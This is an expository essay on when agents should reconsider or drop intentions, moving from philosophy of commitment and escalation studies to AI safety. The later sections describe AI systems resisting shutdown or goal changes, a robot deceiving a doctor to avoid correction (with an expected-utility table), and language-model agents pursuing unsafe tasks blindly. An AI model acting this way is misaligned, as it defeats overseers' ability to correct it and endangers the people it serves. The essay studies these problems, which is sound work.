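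He finds a small problem with this version and a large one. The small problem is that a margin of 20 units of desirability means nothing without a scale, just as a difference of 20 degrees means nothing until we know the temperature scale. The designer can fix this by choosing a threshold to suit the scale. The large problem is that the agent has to work out how desirable each option is, which is more or less what it does when it deliberates, so the test would save almost nothing.

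Cariani proposes comparing options on the separate factors that make them desirable, which he calls determinants. In Tileworld, these include a hole's points and its distance. A determinant is "known" if the agent can read it off immediately or estimate it reliably with very little effort relative to the time available. The agent reconsiders if an alternative is much better than its current choice on at least one known determinant, even if it is worse on others.

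In his formal version, o is an option outside the current plan. Q(o) is the question that o answers, such as "Which hole should I fill?", and A(Q(o)) is the answer to which the agent has already committed itself. The function dₙ gives an option's score on determinant n, and τ(dₙ) is the threshold for that determinant. Option o goes to deliberation if, for some n:

dₙ(o) − dₙ(A(Q(o))) > τ(dₙ)

The agent doesn't need this test for options that would help it carry out its existing plan, because it deliberates about those anyway. The test also doesn't apply to an option when the agent has no current answer to the question. Cariani thinks ordinary planning should raise new questions when they become relevant.

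He works through a case in which the agent can fill a 2-point hole four tiles away or a 5-point hole six tiles away. It chooses the 5-point hole. A 7-point hole then appears, which is another possible answer to the question of which hole to fill. This hole is worth 2 points more than the chosen one, so the agent reconsiders if its threshold for points is less than 2. Whether it then changes course depends on how it weighs points against distance when it deliberates.

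Pollack and Ringuette's rule is the special case in which points are the only determinant. Adding distance corrects one of its mistakes. In the earlier example with a threshold of 2 points, the agent ignored hole C, the best of the three, because it was worth only 1 point more than the current target. But the complete route to fill hole C was 7 steps, compared with 10 for the target, so an agent with a separate distance threshold of 2 steps would consider it.

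Some determinants are less obvious. Suppose the agent wants exactly 100 points, has 99, and is heading for a 3-point hole ten steps away when a 1-point hole appears five steps away. The new hole might be worth too little and be too far away to pass the usual thresholds. Cariani would add "brings the total to 100" as a separate determinant. This gives the right answer, but somebody or something has to recognise that the new determinant matters.

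He suggests that an agent could keep a rough model of its own preferences to decide when to deliberate, and use its full preferences when it does. The idea comes from research on explaining AI systems, in which a simpler program approximates the decisions of a complicated one. However, if the rough model omitted something important, the agent would not be prompted to consult its full preferences.

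Monitoring more determinants reduces this risk but causes more false alarms, since an option needs to do well on only one of them to trigger deliberation. Suppose each determinant has a 5% chance of triggering a pointless deliberation, independently of the others. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 10% with two determinants and about 40% with ten. The designer could raise the thresholds to compensate, but the agent would then miss more good options.

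Cariani's paper contains no simulations of the rule, and he says that comparing it with the alternatives is urgent. For now, the rule is worth trying because it fits the resource constraint and handles examples that the simpler tests get wrong, but this doesn't show how often it would prompt an agent to deliberate at the right time.

### What if the agent monitors the wrong things?

Suppose the hospital robot monitors distance, deadlines and the number of deliveries it can complete. A doctor then records that the drug would harm the patient in Room 12. The delivery is as short as before and still on time, and no other errand scores much better, so Cariani's rule does not prompt the robot to reconsider.

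Cariani accepts that determinants the agent does not immediately know have no effect on the test. He thinks this is right, because otherwise all but the most cautious agents would get bogged down in complicated questions just to decide whether to deliberate. This is reasonable for holes in Tileworld, where a missed opportunity loses the agent a few points, but much less so when the robot might injure someone.

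The designer can easily fix part of the problem by making harm a determinant and linking it to the patient's record, where the robot can read a warning with almost no computation. She should also include "do not deliver" among the answers to the question of what to do with the drug. Unlike Pollack and Ringuette's test, these changes let the robot find that stopping is much less harmful than delivering, even if it has no other errand.

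But some harms take effort to discover. The label on the bottle may be wrong, or the patient may have told a nurse about an allergy that nobody recorded. Cariani's rule excludes such facts because the agent can't learn them easily, whereas under the rule pg > c, the effort worth spending depends on the stakes. Suppose that one delivery in 500 would cause serious harm for a reason the robot does not monitor, and that preventing the harm is worth 10,000 units. A thorough check that always discovered the danger would be worth up to 20 units per delivery, even when nothing suggests a problem.

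A designer could therefore use Cariani's rule for most of the journey and require a thorough check just before the robot hands over the drug. The robot might scan the bottle and ask a nurse whether anything has changed. It would do this once per delivery, however many messages arrived on the way, so checking would take limited time and effort. The check would work only if the robot took what it found into account when deliberating. A robot that valued only completed deliveries could learn of the allergy at the door, reconsider, and still hand over the drug.

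## Is it rational to keep an intention when the reasons for it have weakened?

An agent saves time by not reconsidering most of its intentions, but this does not settle what it should do once it knows that its reasons for one have weakened. Philosophers disagree about whether having committed to a goal matters in itself. Bratman holds that a person needs a special reason to give up a plan she has adopted, as Millgram explains in *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, a review of Bratman's later essays. Tenenbaum argues in *Minimalism about Intention* that philosophers have given intentions too large a role in practical rationality and that most of this role belongs to actions.

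### Bratman's two-level answer

People usually keep an intention without thinking about it. Bratman judges whether this is rational by the habits behind it. If it was rational for someone to form an intention, and she has kept it because of reasonable habits about when to reconsider, then it is rational for her to carry it out. These habits are reasonable if they serve her long-term interests well enough.

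Suppose a driver plans her route every morning and ignores minor traffic reports on the way. Over a year, this habit saves her ten hours of thinking but adds three hours in queues. One morning she ignores a report and loses 20 minutes. She would have done better to reconsider, but Bratman would not call her irrational, because her habit is a good one. He would call her irrational if she had ignored a report that the bridge ahead had collapsed, since no reasonable habit would lead her to do that.

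Bratman's answer has two levels. The consequences justify the habit of not reconsidering, and the habit justifies keeping the intention in a particular case. Some moral philosophers defend rules in the same way, and J. J. C. Smart accused them of "rule worship", since it is unclear why someone should follow a useful rule when she can see that breaking it would do more good this time. Bratman tries to avoid this objection by letting the habit justify only cases in which the agent doesn't deliberate. Once a driver has deliberated and concluded that another route is better, the general usefulness of her habit is no reason to stay on the old one.

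He contrasts his view with an unrestricted version, which he attributes to Edward McClennen, in which a useful policy can justify keeping a plan even after reflection. But he conjectures that the unrestricted version may suit AI researchers designing an agent with limited resources. This makes some sense, since a designer has to fix the filter override in advance and can judge it only by its overall performance. However, a policy of always completing deliveries might do well over a year and still send the hospital robot to Room 12 with a drug it knows to be harmful. A policy with an exception for known harm would do better, so average performance does not favour the rigid policy.

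### Can a decision create a reason?

The bootstrapping objection is that deciding to do something cannot by itself create a reason to do it. Bratman himself raised it against the idea that an intention is one more reason to weigh alongside the others.

In one of Michael Bratman's examples, he can take either of two equally good routes to San Francisco, Highway 280 or Highway 101, and he settles on 280 long before he reaches the junction. In a changed version of the example, 101 is five minutes quicker and he chose 280 carelessly. If his decision added a reason worth ten minutes, the slower road would become the right choice. By the same reasoning, anyone could make a foolish act sensible just by deciding to do it.

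Bratman replies that an intention provides a "framework reason". It affects which options the agent considers and which problems she works on, such as when to change lanes for the exit, while her desires and beliefs still determine how good each option is. After choosing Highway 280, he stops comparing it with 101, but the choice does not make 280 a better route. The careless decision does not become rational either, because Bratman's test requires the agent to have formed the intention rationally.

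This reply works as long as the driver does not reconsider his route. If he learns from the radio at the junction that 101 is now much quicker, his earlier choice adds no reason to take 280. He should switch unless the drawbacks of switching outweigh the time saved. Bratman's account therefore gives intentions authority over what an agent thinks about, but not much over what she should conclude.

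Hinchman (2017), in *Narrative and the Stability of Intention*, finds it puzzling that forming an intention makes it rational, from the agent's own point of view, to follow through later even if she would drop the intention on thinking again. He asks why her view at the time of action shouldn't decide the matter. He develops his answer by criticising Bratman and Richard Holton, and argues that a person who commits herself expects to be "swept along" by a story about what she is doing. A runner near the end of a marathon, for example, may see herself as someone finishing a race she has trained for all year. This seems to describe commitment well, but people can also be swept along by projects they ought to abandon.

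### Resolutions and temptation

Holton defends a stronger kind of persistence in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*. He focuses on resolutions, which Ferrero (2012) describes in a review of the book as a special kind of intention aimed at resisting temptation. Like ordinary intentions, resolutions save the agent from repeating her deliberation, but they also protect her decision from being revised at a later time when she expects to judge badly.

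Holton's defence of keeping a resolution depends on the distinction between reconsidering an intention and revising it. Suppose someone resolves to go running every morning at six. When the alarm rings, it is cold, and staying in bed seems better. If she reconsidered, she would probably revise her resolution and stay in bed, and that decision would fit her judgement at the time. It can still be rational for her not to reconsider, because she knew the night before that she would be tempted to stay in bed, and the resolution was meant to help her resist that temptation.

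The distinction also changes what counts as weakness of will. Holton defines it as being too ready to abandon one's resolutions, whereas the traditional view defines it as acting against one's own judgement of what is best. He departs from the traditional view because, as a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews article on *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* points out, someone who breaks a resolution has often changed her judgement by the time she acts. A runner who stays in bed, for example, may sincerely think that she needs the sleep. On Holton's definition, a man who orders a steak while thinking he should stop eating meat is behaving oddly if he never resolved to stop, and is weak-willed if he did.

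*Weakness of will as intention-violation* (2007) explains that Holton counts revising an intention as weakness of will only if the person should not have revised it in those circumstances. If the runner wakes with a sprained ankle, she has a reason to stay in bed that her resolution was never meant to resist. Cases are difficult when a temptation looks like a good reason. A slight soreness in the ankle might be an injury or an excuse, and she has to judge which at the moment when she wants to stay in bed.

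In Holton's account, a resolution combines an intention to do something with a second intention not to let contrary desires deflect the first. Liberman (2016) objects in *Reconsidering Resolutions* that temptation can weaken the second intention as easily as the first. A person who no longer sees why she should run may also no longer see why she should resist her wish to stay in bed. The objection shows that a second intention does not guarantee success, but it does not show that resolutions are useless, since the runner may get out of bed out of habit before thinking about it.

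### Does commitment need rules of its own?

Tenenbaum's challenge is more general. He holds that principles about action can explain most of what principles about intentions are meant to explain. Bratman argues for several requirements that apply specifically to intentions, and Tenenbaum notes that other philosophers have restated even traditional principles of practical rationality in terms of intentions. This approach is attractive partly because intentions can seem to be under an agent's rational control in a way that her actions are not.

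Applied to persistence, this gives a dilemma in which a special rule about keeping intentions seems either unnecessary or wrong. Suppose a nurse is taking a drug to a patient. If she wanders off halfway for no reason, we can criticise her without such a rule, because she has failed to do something she still has good reason to do. If she has good reason to stop, a rule requiring her to continue would be bad advice.

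Defenders of Bratman can reply that the nurse often doesn't know which of these situations she is in, and finding out takes time. But it isn't clear that this requires a special rule either. Reconsidering is an action, and she can weigh its benefits and drawbacks as she would for any other. She can do this with the rule pg > c from the previous section, which gives no extra weight to having made a commitment.

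Temptation is a harder case for Tenenbaum's side. The warm bed distorts the runner's estimate of what she would gain by changing her mind, so she may do better if she doesn't act on that estimate. A critic could still say that last night's judgement is better evidence about what she has reason to do than her judgement in bed. On this explanation, commitment needs no authority of its own, but she still needs some way to remember at six o'clock which judgement to trust.

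### The toxin puzzle

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a case in which someone is offered money just for intending to do something. An eccentric billionaire shows her a toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day, with no lasting effects. He will pay her a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will check whether she has the intention. She doesn't have to drink the toxin to keep the money, which will be in her account hours before she is due to drink it.

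She would gladly be ill for a day for a million dollars. But she can foresee that by the afternoon she will either have the money or not, and drinking the toxin won't change that. If she plans to change her mind after midnight, she doesn't intend to drink it. The contract also forbids her to hire a hitman to kill her if she fails to drink, sign away her assets on the same condition, have a hypnotist implant the intention, or arrange to forget the relevant facts.

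Kavka explains the toxin puzzle by treating intentions as dispositions to act that are based on reasons for acting. The agent is offered a million dollars to intend to drink the toxin, but she has no reason to drink it and a good reason not to. He concludes that intentions are "only partly volitional" and that people cannot intend whatever they like, just as they cannot believe whatever they like. Mele (2021), in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, adds that although most commentators discuss whether the intention would be rational, the puzzle also raises questions about what intending is.

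Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) help show where the theories disagree. Their "linking principle" connects the rationality of forming an intention with that of carrying it out, so an agent who expects that drinking the toxin will be irrational cannot rationally intend to drink it. On the standard view, whether an action is rational depends on how the agent ranks her options when she acts. Anyone who accepts both principles must turn down the million, and will also give in to ordinary temptation.

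A theory of "strong resolution" keeps the linking principle but uses the agent's ranking of her options when she made the resolution. This makes it rational for her to resist temptation, but also to drink the toxin. An objection in the notes is that this makes her too much like a machine locked into its plan.

In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman (2009) looks for a position between these two. As the lecture notes present it, he adds a "no regret" condition, which is met if, at the end of the plan, the agent would be glad she had kept to it and would regret it if she had not. Someone with a policy of drinking one glass of wine at dinner may want a second when the bottle is in front of her. The next morning, she will be glad if she refused it and sorry if she did not, so she can rationally keep to her policy. Drinking the toxin does not meet the condition. Once the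 illness is over, the agent will not be glad she drank it, because she would have kept the million anyway.

David Gauthier's view allows her to drink. Mintoff (2022), in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational*, quotes Gauthier's condition that it is rational to make a commitment and act on it if one expects one's life to go better than if one had made no commitment. Suppose she would pay $10,000 to avoid the illness. If she commits and drinks, she is $990,000 better off than if she had never committed, so the condition is met. She would be better off by the full million if she didn't drink, but Gauthier's condition doesn't require the action to be the best one available in the afternoon.

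Gauthier's best argument is that only agents who follow his rule can collect the prize honestly. This shows that being such an agent is advantageous, but not that drinking the toxin in the afternoon is rational. Kavka's distinction between reasons to intend and reasons to act is meant to separate these two claims.

Holton's defence of resolutions does not obviously help the toxin drinker, because her reluctance in the afternoon rests on an accurate view of her situation, whereas the runner's judgement at six is probably distorted. On an approach like Tenenbaum's, the case against drinking is even simpler, because neither the action nor its results give her a reason to drink.

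### Justified persistence and sunk costs

A sunk cost is money, time or effort that an agent has already spent and cannot recover. In 1981, Senator Sasser defended a waterway project in the US Congress by arguing that stopping it so late would waste the funds already invested. But that money was gone whether or not anyone finished the waterway. Finishing it made sense only if the future benefits would exceed the remaining costs.

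It can be sensible to finish a project that nobody should have started, if finishing it will earn more than the remaining cost. Suppose that a company has spent $90 million on a factory and needs another $10 million to complete it. If the factory will earn $15 million, the company should finish it, although it will lose $85 million overall. If the factory will earn only $5 million, the company should stop.

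An agent is therefore justified in persisting only for reasons that concern the future: reconsidering would take time, past work has made the goal easier to reach, or she has reason to distrust her later judgment. If none of these applies and she continues because of what she has already put in, she is honouring a sunk cost.

Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020), in *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, tested this by letting participants exchange a lottery they had worked to earn for one that was clearly better. Even so, 23% kept the original. People's general tendency to overvalue what they own accounted for only about a third of the effect.

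### Staw's investment study

The best-known experiment on persisting with a losing project is by Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*. He asked 240 business students to role-play making investment decisions for a company. He varied whether the student was personally responsible for an earlier investment and whether that investment had turned out well or badly. Each student then decided how much more money to put into it.

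Researchers usually vary responsibility by having one group choose between two investments at the start, while the other group inherits someone else's choice (Davis and Bobko, 1986). This comparison matters because investing more after a loss can be reasonable. A struggling division may need money to recover, and Staw (1981), in *The Escalation of Commitment To a Course of Action*, acknowledges that people can often recoup their losses by committing more. But both groups see the same results, and who made the first choice doesn't affect future returns.

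Staw found that students invested most when they were responsible for a choice that had gone badly. He took this to mean they were trying to justify their earlier decision. In *Escalation of Commitment in Individual and Group Decision Making*, Bazerman, Giuliano and Appelman (1984) later used a similar role-play with 183 people to compare individuals with groups and to test whether self-justification explained the effect.

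Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey offer a less dramatic explanation in *Preference-based escalation*. People who choose an investment usually prefer it, while those who inherit one may or may not. Suppose half of all participants favour Division A. Everyone who chose A favours it, but only about half of those who inherited it do. Those who chose A would then put more money into it on average, even if nobody felt any need for self-justification.

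The results of repeating the experiment are mixed:

- Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, reran Staw's condition of high responsibility and bad results and observed no escalation. Some participants reduced their funding.
- Schoorman and Holahan (1996), in *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior*, tested 257 undergraduates. Responsibility and bad results both contributed to escalation, but it could occur without them.
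- Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, found no escalation among 365 participants, who simply invested more in the more promising projects.
- *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), whose replications were preregistered, found partial support for Staw's account of responsibility.

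FORRT's replication record for *Knee-deep in the big muddy* lists the failed 2021 replication and one mixed result from 2022. Yet in the introduction to a meta-analysis of the wider literature, Sleesman (2012) calls persisting with a losing course of action one of the "most robust and costly decision errors" in organisational research.

These findings are compatible because the meta-analysis covers many causes of persistence, while the replications test only one. People sometimes carry on with failing projects for too long, but the evidence that they do so because they feel responsible for the first decision is much weaker.

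### When does a commitment lapse?

The philosophical theories give different reasons for dropping a commitment. The table applies them to a human courier who learns on the way to Room 12 that the drug would harm the patient, and who cares about this.

| View | When the commitment lapses | What the courier should do |
|---|---|---|
| Bratman | A reasonable habit would prompt her to reconsider, and on reflection she finds better reason to stop. | Stop. A habit of ignoring such news would not be reasonable. |
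| Holton | She has a good reason to stop that is not the temptation she resolved to resist. | Stop. A medical warning is not a temptation. |
| Gauthier | She expects carrying on to leave her worse off than if she had never committed. | Stop, unless the commitment has already brought her a benefit that she values more than avoiding the harm. |
| Tenenbaum | Her reasons for acting favour stopping. | Stop. Her earlier decision is no reason to continue. |

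Gauthier's view comes closest to defending a fanatical agent. If somebody had paid the courier a large sum in advance for sincerely intending the delivery, Gauthier's condition might permit her to complete it. But a harm that mattered more to her than the payment would end the commitment. An agent with Cohen and Levesque's persistent goal would keep it despite any such harm, as long as she believed that the goal was unachieved and still possible.

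Bratman and Tenenbaum differ more when the courier misses a sign that something is wrong. Suppose the patient has gone home, and the courier skims past a message about the empty bed among 500 others. Bratman can call her rational for walking to the empty room if her habit of skimming messages is a good one. Tenenbaum holds that the trip had no point, though he could still excuse her for not knowing that the patient had left.

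All four verdicts on the harmful drug depend on the courier caring about the patient. Suppose the hospital robot values nothing except completed deliveries. A habit of ignoring medical warnings would serve its aims, and it would have nothing to regret after handing over the drug. Bratman and Gauthier judge persistence by what the agent wants, so their theories give this robot no reason to stop. To make it stop, its designer would have to give it different goals or a way for other people to change the ones it has.

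## Why is an agent that does not revise its goals dangerous, and do AI systems behave this way?

A robot that values only completed deliveries will not stop itself in case (d), where a doctor has withdrawn the prescription because the drug would harm the patient, so somebody else has to stop it. An agent that does not revise its goals is dangerous because it may treat people's attempts to stop it as obstacles, and it gets better at overcoming obstacles as it becomes more capable. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that agents built on language models, which are programs trained to predict and produce text, often carry on with tasks they should abandon, but not that they hold on to a goal as a fanatical agent does.

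### How does persistence lead to harm?

In case (d), somebody told the robot to get a drug to Room 12 by noon without adding "provided that the drug will help the patient", because any nurse would take this for granted. Most instructions leave out conditions of this kind. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, think programmers are increasingly unlikely to specify goals perfectly at the first attempt as those goals become more complex. They mention that Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary search program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One resulting design used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio and picked up signals from nearby computers.

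A missing condition does little damage if the agent drops the goal when somebody points out the omission. A persistent agent instead looks for another way to achieve the goal. Suppose the doctor tells the pharmacy to withhold the drug. A robot with a persistent goal treats this as an obstacle, like a broken lift, so it might try the emergency cupboard on another ward. If a nurse blocks the doorway, it might wait until she leaves. The robot can do this without being hostile to either of them, because it considers their actions only as a help or hindrance to the delivery.

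The robot may also never consider stopping. Returning the drug to the pharmacy conflicts with delivering it, so IRMA's filter would exclude that option unless something triggered the override. If medical warnings don't trigger the override, the robot can plan the delivery at length without considering whether to make it, even though the stakes are high enough to justify reconsidering.

Greater capability makes a fanatical agent more dangerous, because fewer obstacles will make it give up. People can stop such an agent by convincing it that its goal is impossible. Locking the drug away stops a delivery robot that can only roll along corridors and open its drawer, but a robot that can also order drugs and persuade a porter to fetch them has good reason to think that the delivery is still possible, so it carries on.

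### Would an agent protect its goals?

The doctor could ask the robot's programmers to delete the goal. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost all advanced AI systems would protect themselves against such a change. His argument concerns systems with a utility function, which scores each outcome by how desirable it is. Such a system chooses the action with the highest expected utility, and it evaluates a proposed change of goal by its current goal.

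Suppose the robot's utility is 1 if the drug reaches Room 12 by noon and 0 otherwise. The robot expects a 95% chance of success if it keeps its goal and a 2% chance if the programmers delete it, because somebody else would then have to bring the drug. Allowing the deletion therefore has an expected utility of 0.02, compared with 0.95 for preventing it. The programmers' reasons do not affect the calculation. Soares and colleagues add that the agent would have the same incentive to prevent the change even if it knew that its programmers had meant to give it a different goal.

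Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of a robot that plays chess. The robot tries to stop people from turning it off, because it would then play no more chess. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that the robot would resist an attempt to make it value checkers as well as chess, since it would then play less chess.

Omohundro also explains why he expects AI systems to have utility functions. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles, using up time and energy without getting anywhere it likes better. He expects a self-modifying system to remove such inconsistencies until it behaves as if it were maximising expected utility.

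He allows for a few exceptions. A system might delete part of a very large utility function to save storage if it did not expect to need that part. It might also adopt a desire for revenge and reveal it to deter others from attacking. *Rational agents have universal drives* adds that a defeated military system would rather accept a change that preserved some of its goals than be destroyed. In the last two cases, the system accepts new goals because doing so serves its old ones.

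The argument assumes that the agent cares about the future beyond its next step, can predict how a change to its own program would affect that future, and can prevent the change. A simple hospital robot might be unable to make that prediction. It could take a harmful drug to Room 12 despite every warning and still do nothing to stop a programmer from deleting the task, because it has no beliefs about its own program. A chess robot might abandon an opening as soon as it went badly but protect its goal of playing chess. Fanatical commitment to an intention and protection of a final goal are therefore separate properties.

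Thorstad (2026) points out another assumption in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Survival may help an agent achieve one of its goals but conflict with others, such as respecting what people want, so whether the agent resists shutdown depends on which goals it has and how much weight it gives them. Thorstad focuses mainly on arguments that AI could cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. These arguments require agents to resist shutdown in situations where their actions would lead to such a disaster, which would interfere with many goals an agent might have.

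This objection shows that Omohundro's conclusion does not follow for every agent with goals. It is less reassuring about case (d), because harming one patient does not interfere with the robot's other deliveries. A persistent delivery goal would also displace any goal of keeping her safe.

### Does the danger lie in the goal?

Omohundro argues that an agent can be dangerous even if its goal is harmless. He expects the chess robot to break into other machines and steal resources, behaving "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess", because it can always use more resources to play more chess. One reply is that persistence is harmless unless something is wrong with the goal, as in Tileworld, where the agents persistently walked towards their holes and never hurt anyone.

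But this depends on the goal being open-ended. A robot whose goal was to finish one game by five o'clock would have little use for stolen computers, and after five it would have no reason to stop anyone from unplugging it. A designer can therefore make a persistent agent much safer by giving it a small goal that has an end.

The hospital robot's goal already has a deadline. After noon, the robot believes that the drug will never reach Room 12 by noon, so it gives up. The deadline stops it from trying all week, but the patient in case (d) may come to harm at half past eleven. The deadline also doesn't limit how the robot pursues the goal, so the designer would also have to restrict what it may do, for example by letting it carry only drugs that a pharmacist hands over.

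She should also limit how certain of success the robot tries to be. A robot with a 99% chance of making its delivery could still raise that chance slightly by making sure nobody can recall it. If it aims for only a 95% chance, it has no need to interfere with anyone.

These limits are useful because some of them work against dangers nobody has foreseen. A robot that can take drugs only from a pharmacist will stop when the pharmacist withholds a drug, whatever the reason. But the limits don't prevent harm that the robot can do through its permitted actions. If the drug is already in the robot's drawer when the doctor withdraws the prescription, the pharmacist can no longer stop the robot by withholding it.

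### Agents that give up too easily

An agent that drops its goals too readily can also be dangerous, because it may stop halfway through a task. Soares and colleagues consider an AI system that is putting up a building when it receives an order to shut down. If it immediately stops controlling the heavy machinery, it may endanger people nearby. If it first takes down what it has built, parts of the system must keep running for hours or days. Similarly, a hospital robot that abandons a delivery might leave a dangerous drug in a corridor.

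Such an agent is also easy to manipulate. A visitor who wants to steal the drug could tell the robot that the delivery has been cancelled. If the robot believes everyone, the patient will go without her medicine.

Suppose a robot is assigned 1,000 deliveries, of which a doctor rightly cancels 2 and visitors falsely cancel 10. If the robot ignores every cancellation, it makes 2 harmful deliveries, and if it accepts every cancellation, it misses 10 that patients need. Changing how readily it gives up only exchanges one kind of mistake for the other. A robot that can recognise the doctor and accepts cancellations only from her avoids both. A designer therefore has to decide who can make an agent revise its goals, as well as how persistent it should be.

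### Who should be able to change an agent's goals?

Soares and colleagues call an agent "corrigible" if it tolerates or assists its creators' attempts to correct it, including by altering it or turning it off. Such an agent doesn't manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair broken safety measures or report the damage, and preserves their ability to correct it when it modifies itself or builds new systems.

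Corrigibility would help when an agent should stop for a reason that nobody listed in advance. In case (d), a corrigible robot stops because the doctor orders it to, even if it knows nothing about drugs. But somebody has to notice the problem and give the order, and the robot is still unsafe if the people it obeys are unsafe.

It may seem easy to get an agent to obey a stop button. Soares and colleagues agree that it is easy for simple machines. The difficulty arises when the agent is intelligent enough to consider disabling the button or talking people out of pressing it. They therefore ask for a utility function that meets five requirements:

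1. The agent shuts down if somebody presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent people from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or cause anyone else to press it.
4. It builds other agents only if they also obey the button.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

The designer could add a penalty for deceiving people or blocking the button. Soares and colleagues object that the agent would still have an incentive to avoid correction, and so to search for methods the penalty did not cover. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element instead of changing the heating.

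Making the agent unsure of its goal doesn't solve the problem either. Their example is an agent that tries to maximise people's inner satisfaction but has to learn what satisfies them. If it learns that certain drugs do, it will drug people and resist their attempts to turn it off. Although it is uncertain about what satisfies people, it is still certain that it should maximise their satisfaction.

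Another approach is to give the agent one utility function for normal work and another for when somebody presses the button. The agent then has to value shutting down just the right amount. Suppose a delivery is worth 10 to the robot and there is a 50% chance that the doctor will press the button. By slightly delaying the delivery, which lowers its value to 9, the robot can hide bad news from her and reduce the chance to 10%, or alarm her and raise it to 90%. The table gives the robot's expected utility for each choice.

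| Value of shutting down after a press | Leave the doctor alone | Hide bad news | Alarm the doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | **8.1** | 0.9 |
| 10 | **10** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | **18.9** |

The robot deceives the doctor to stay on if shutting down is worth too little, and frightens her into turning it off if shutting down is worth too much. A value of 10 works in this example, but the right value changes whenever the robot's prospects change.

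Soares and colleagues analyse a method called utility indifference, based on work by Stuart Armstrong, that adjusts the value automatically. Let Uₙ be the utility function for normal work, Uₛ the one for shutting down, and a the agent's first action. The agent receives Uₙ if nobody presses the button and Uₛ + f(a) if somebody does, where:

f(a) = E[Uₙ | no press; a] − E[Uₛ | press; a]

E stands for the expected value. The correction f(a) makes the expected utility the same whether or not anyone presses the button. The agent therefore shuts down when somebody presses the button, and it won't give up anything just to change the chance of a press.

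However, the agent now acts as if nobody will ever press the button, and this can lead it to cause a press. Suppose it gets a utility of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected utility is 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then goes unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected utility without a press is 10. The correction gives the agent the same expected utility after a press, so it builds the arm. Similarly, a hospital robot might arrange to be shut down whenever a delivery went badly. This violates the third requirement.

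The method also fails the fourth requirement. An agent writing software to control heavy machinery won't accept any inconvenience to make the machinery obey the button, because the correction compensates the agent for whatever it loses under Uₛ by building machinery that ignores the button. Soares and colleagues concluded that no solution to the shutdown problem existed yet.

### Where does the shutdown problem stand now?

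Researchers have since proposed several other solutions and shown that some simple ones cannot work. The philosopher Elliott Thornley states a shorter version of the problem that leaves out the requirement about building other agents. As Thorstad explains, Thornley proves that under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if it stays on will reliably try to keep the button from being pressed. One assumption is that the agent cares about tampering with the button only for its effects. Thorstad notes that some natural responses reject this assumption. For example, a designer might try to build an agent that objects to tampering as such.

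Two other results concern the preferences an agent can be given. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* argues that an agent cannot both be robustly indifferent to shutdown and choose sensibly between actions that carry the same chance of shutdown. According to *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), no single reward summed over time can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements across a class of problems where the agent can, among other things, tamper with its own reward. The second result does not rule out designs that avoid combining safety and performance in one number.

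The main proposals each leave a gap:

- In the Off-Switch Game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), an agent accepts shutdown because it is trying to maximise a person's utility and is unsure what that is. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that making an agent pursue a person's utility is itself a difficult open problem.
- Thornley later proposed an agent that compares possible futures only if they are equally long, so that it has no reason to pay for a longer one. *Corrigibility Transformation* objects that the agent may perform worse and may treat a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty.
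- *Corrigibility Transformation* claims that its own method works for any goal. But it covers only shutting down on request, and relies on the original goal to keep people informed and make the shutdown safe.
- *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes agents that want to be shut down. If such an agent escaped human control, it would turn itself off rather than harm anyone. It might also manipulate people into shutting it down, like the robot in the last row of the table, though the paper argues that this problem is not so serious.

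The gap in the third proposal would matter in the hospital. A robot that stops whenever the doctor orders it to is not much use in case (d) if only the robot has seen the warning and it does not pass it on.

Thorstad adds that the technical solutions impose a high "safety tax", meaning that they make agents perform worse, so researchers need to know how strongly agents resist shutdown to decide whether the solutions are worth the lost performance. This is reasonable for machines that people can easily unplug. But if an agent could prevent people from correcting it, its designers would have to solve the problem before they found out how strongly it resisted.

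### Do language-model agents carry on when they should stop?

Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, tested agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. They define "blind goal-directedness" as a tendency to pursue the user's goal regardless of whether it is feasible, safe or sensible in context. Their test, BLIND-ACT, has 90 tasks on a simulated desktop computer, 30 for each of three patterns of this behavior. The agents had up to 15 steps per task.

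Another language model judged whether the agent in each run showed an intention to pursue the goal blindly and whether it fully carried out that intention. The judge agreed with human reviewers 93.75% of the time on a sample of 48 runs. The table gives the averages for nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

| Pattern | Example | Blind intention | Carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring context | The user asks the agent to post the contents of a file as a comment, and the file contains a death threat. | 81.1% | 52.5% |
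| Guessing when the request is unclear | The user asks the agent to run a script that tidies a folder. There are two scripts, and one deletes everything. | 74.0% | 42.6% |
| Contradictory or impossible goals | The user asks the agent to reserve 20,000 GB on a disk. | 87.4% | 28.9% |
| All tasks | | 80.8% | 41.3% |

The tasks that involve context are most like case (d), because the request sounds harmless and the agent discovers a reason to stop only while carrying it out. Shayegani and colleagues found that agents often focused on where to click and did not consider whether to continue.

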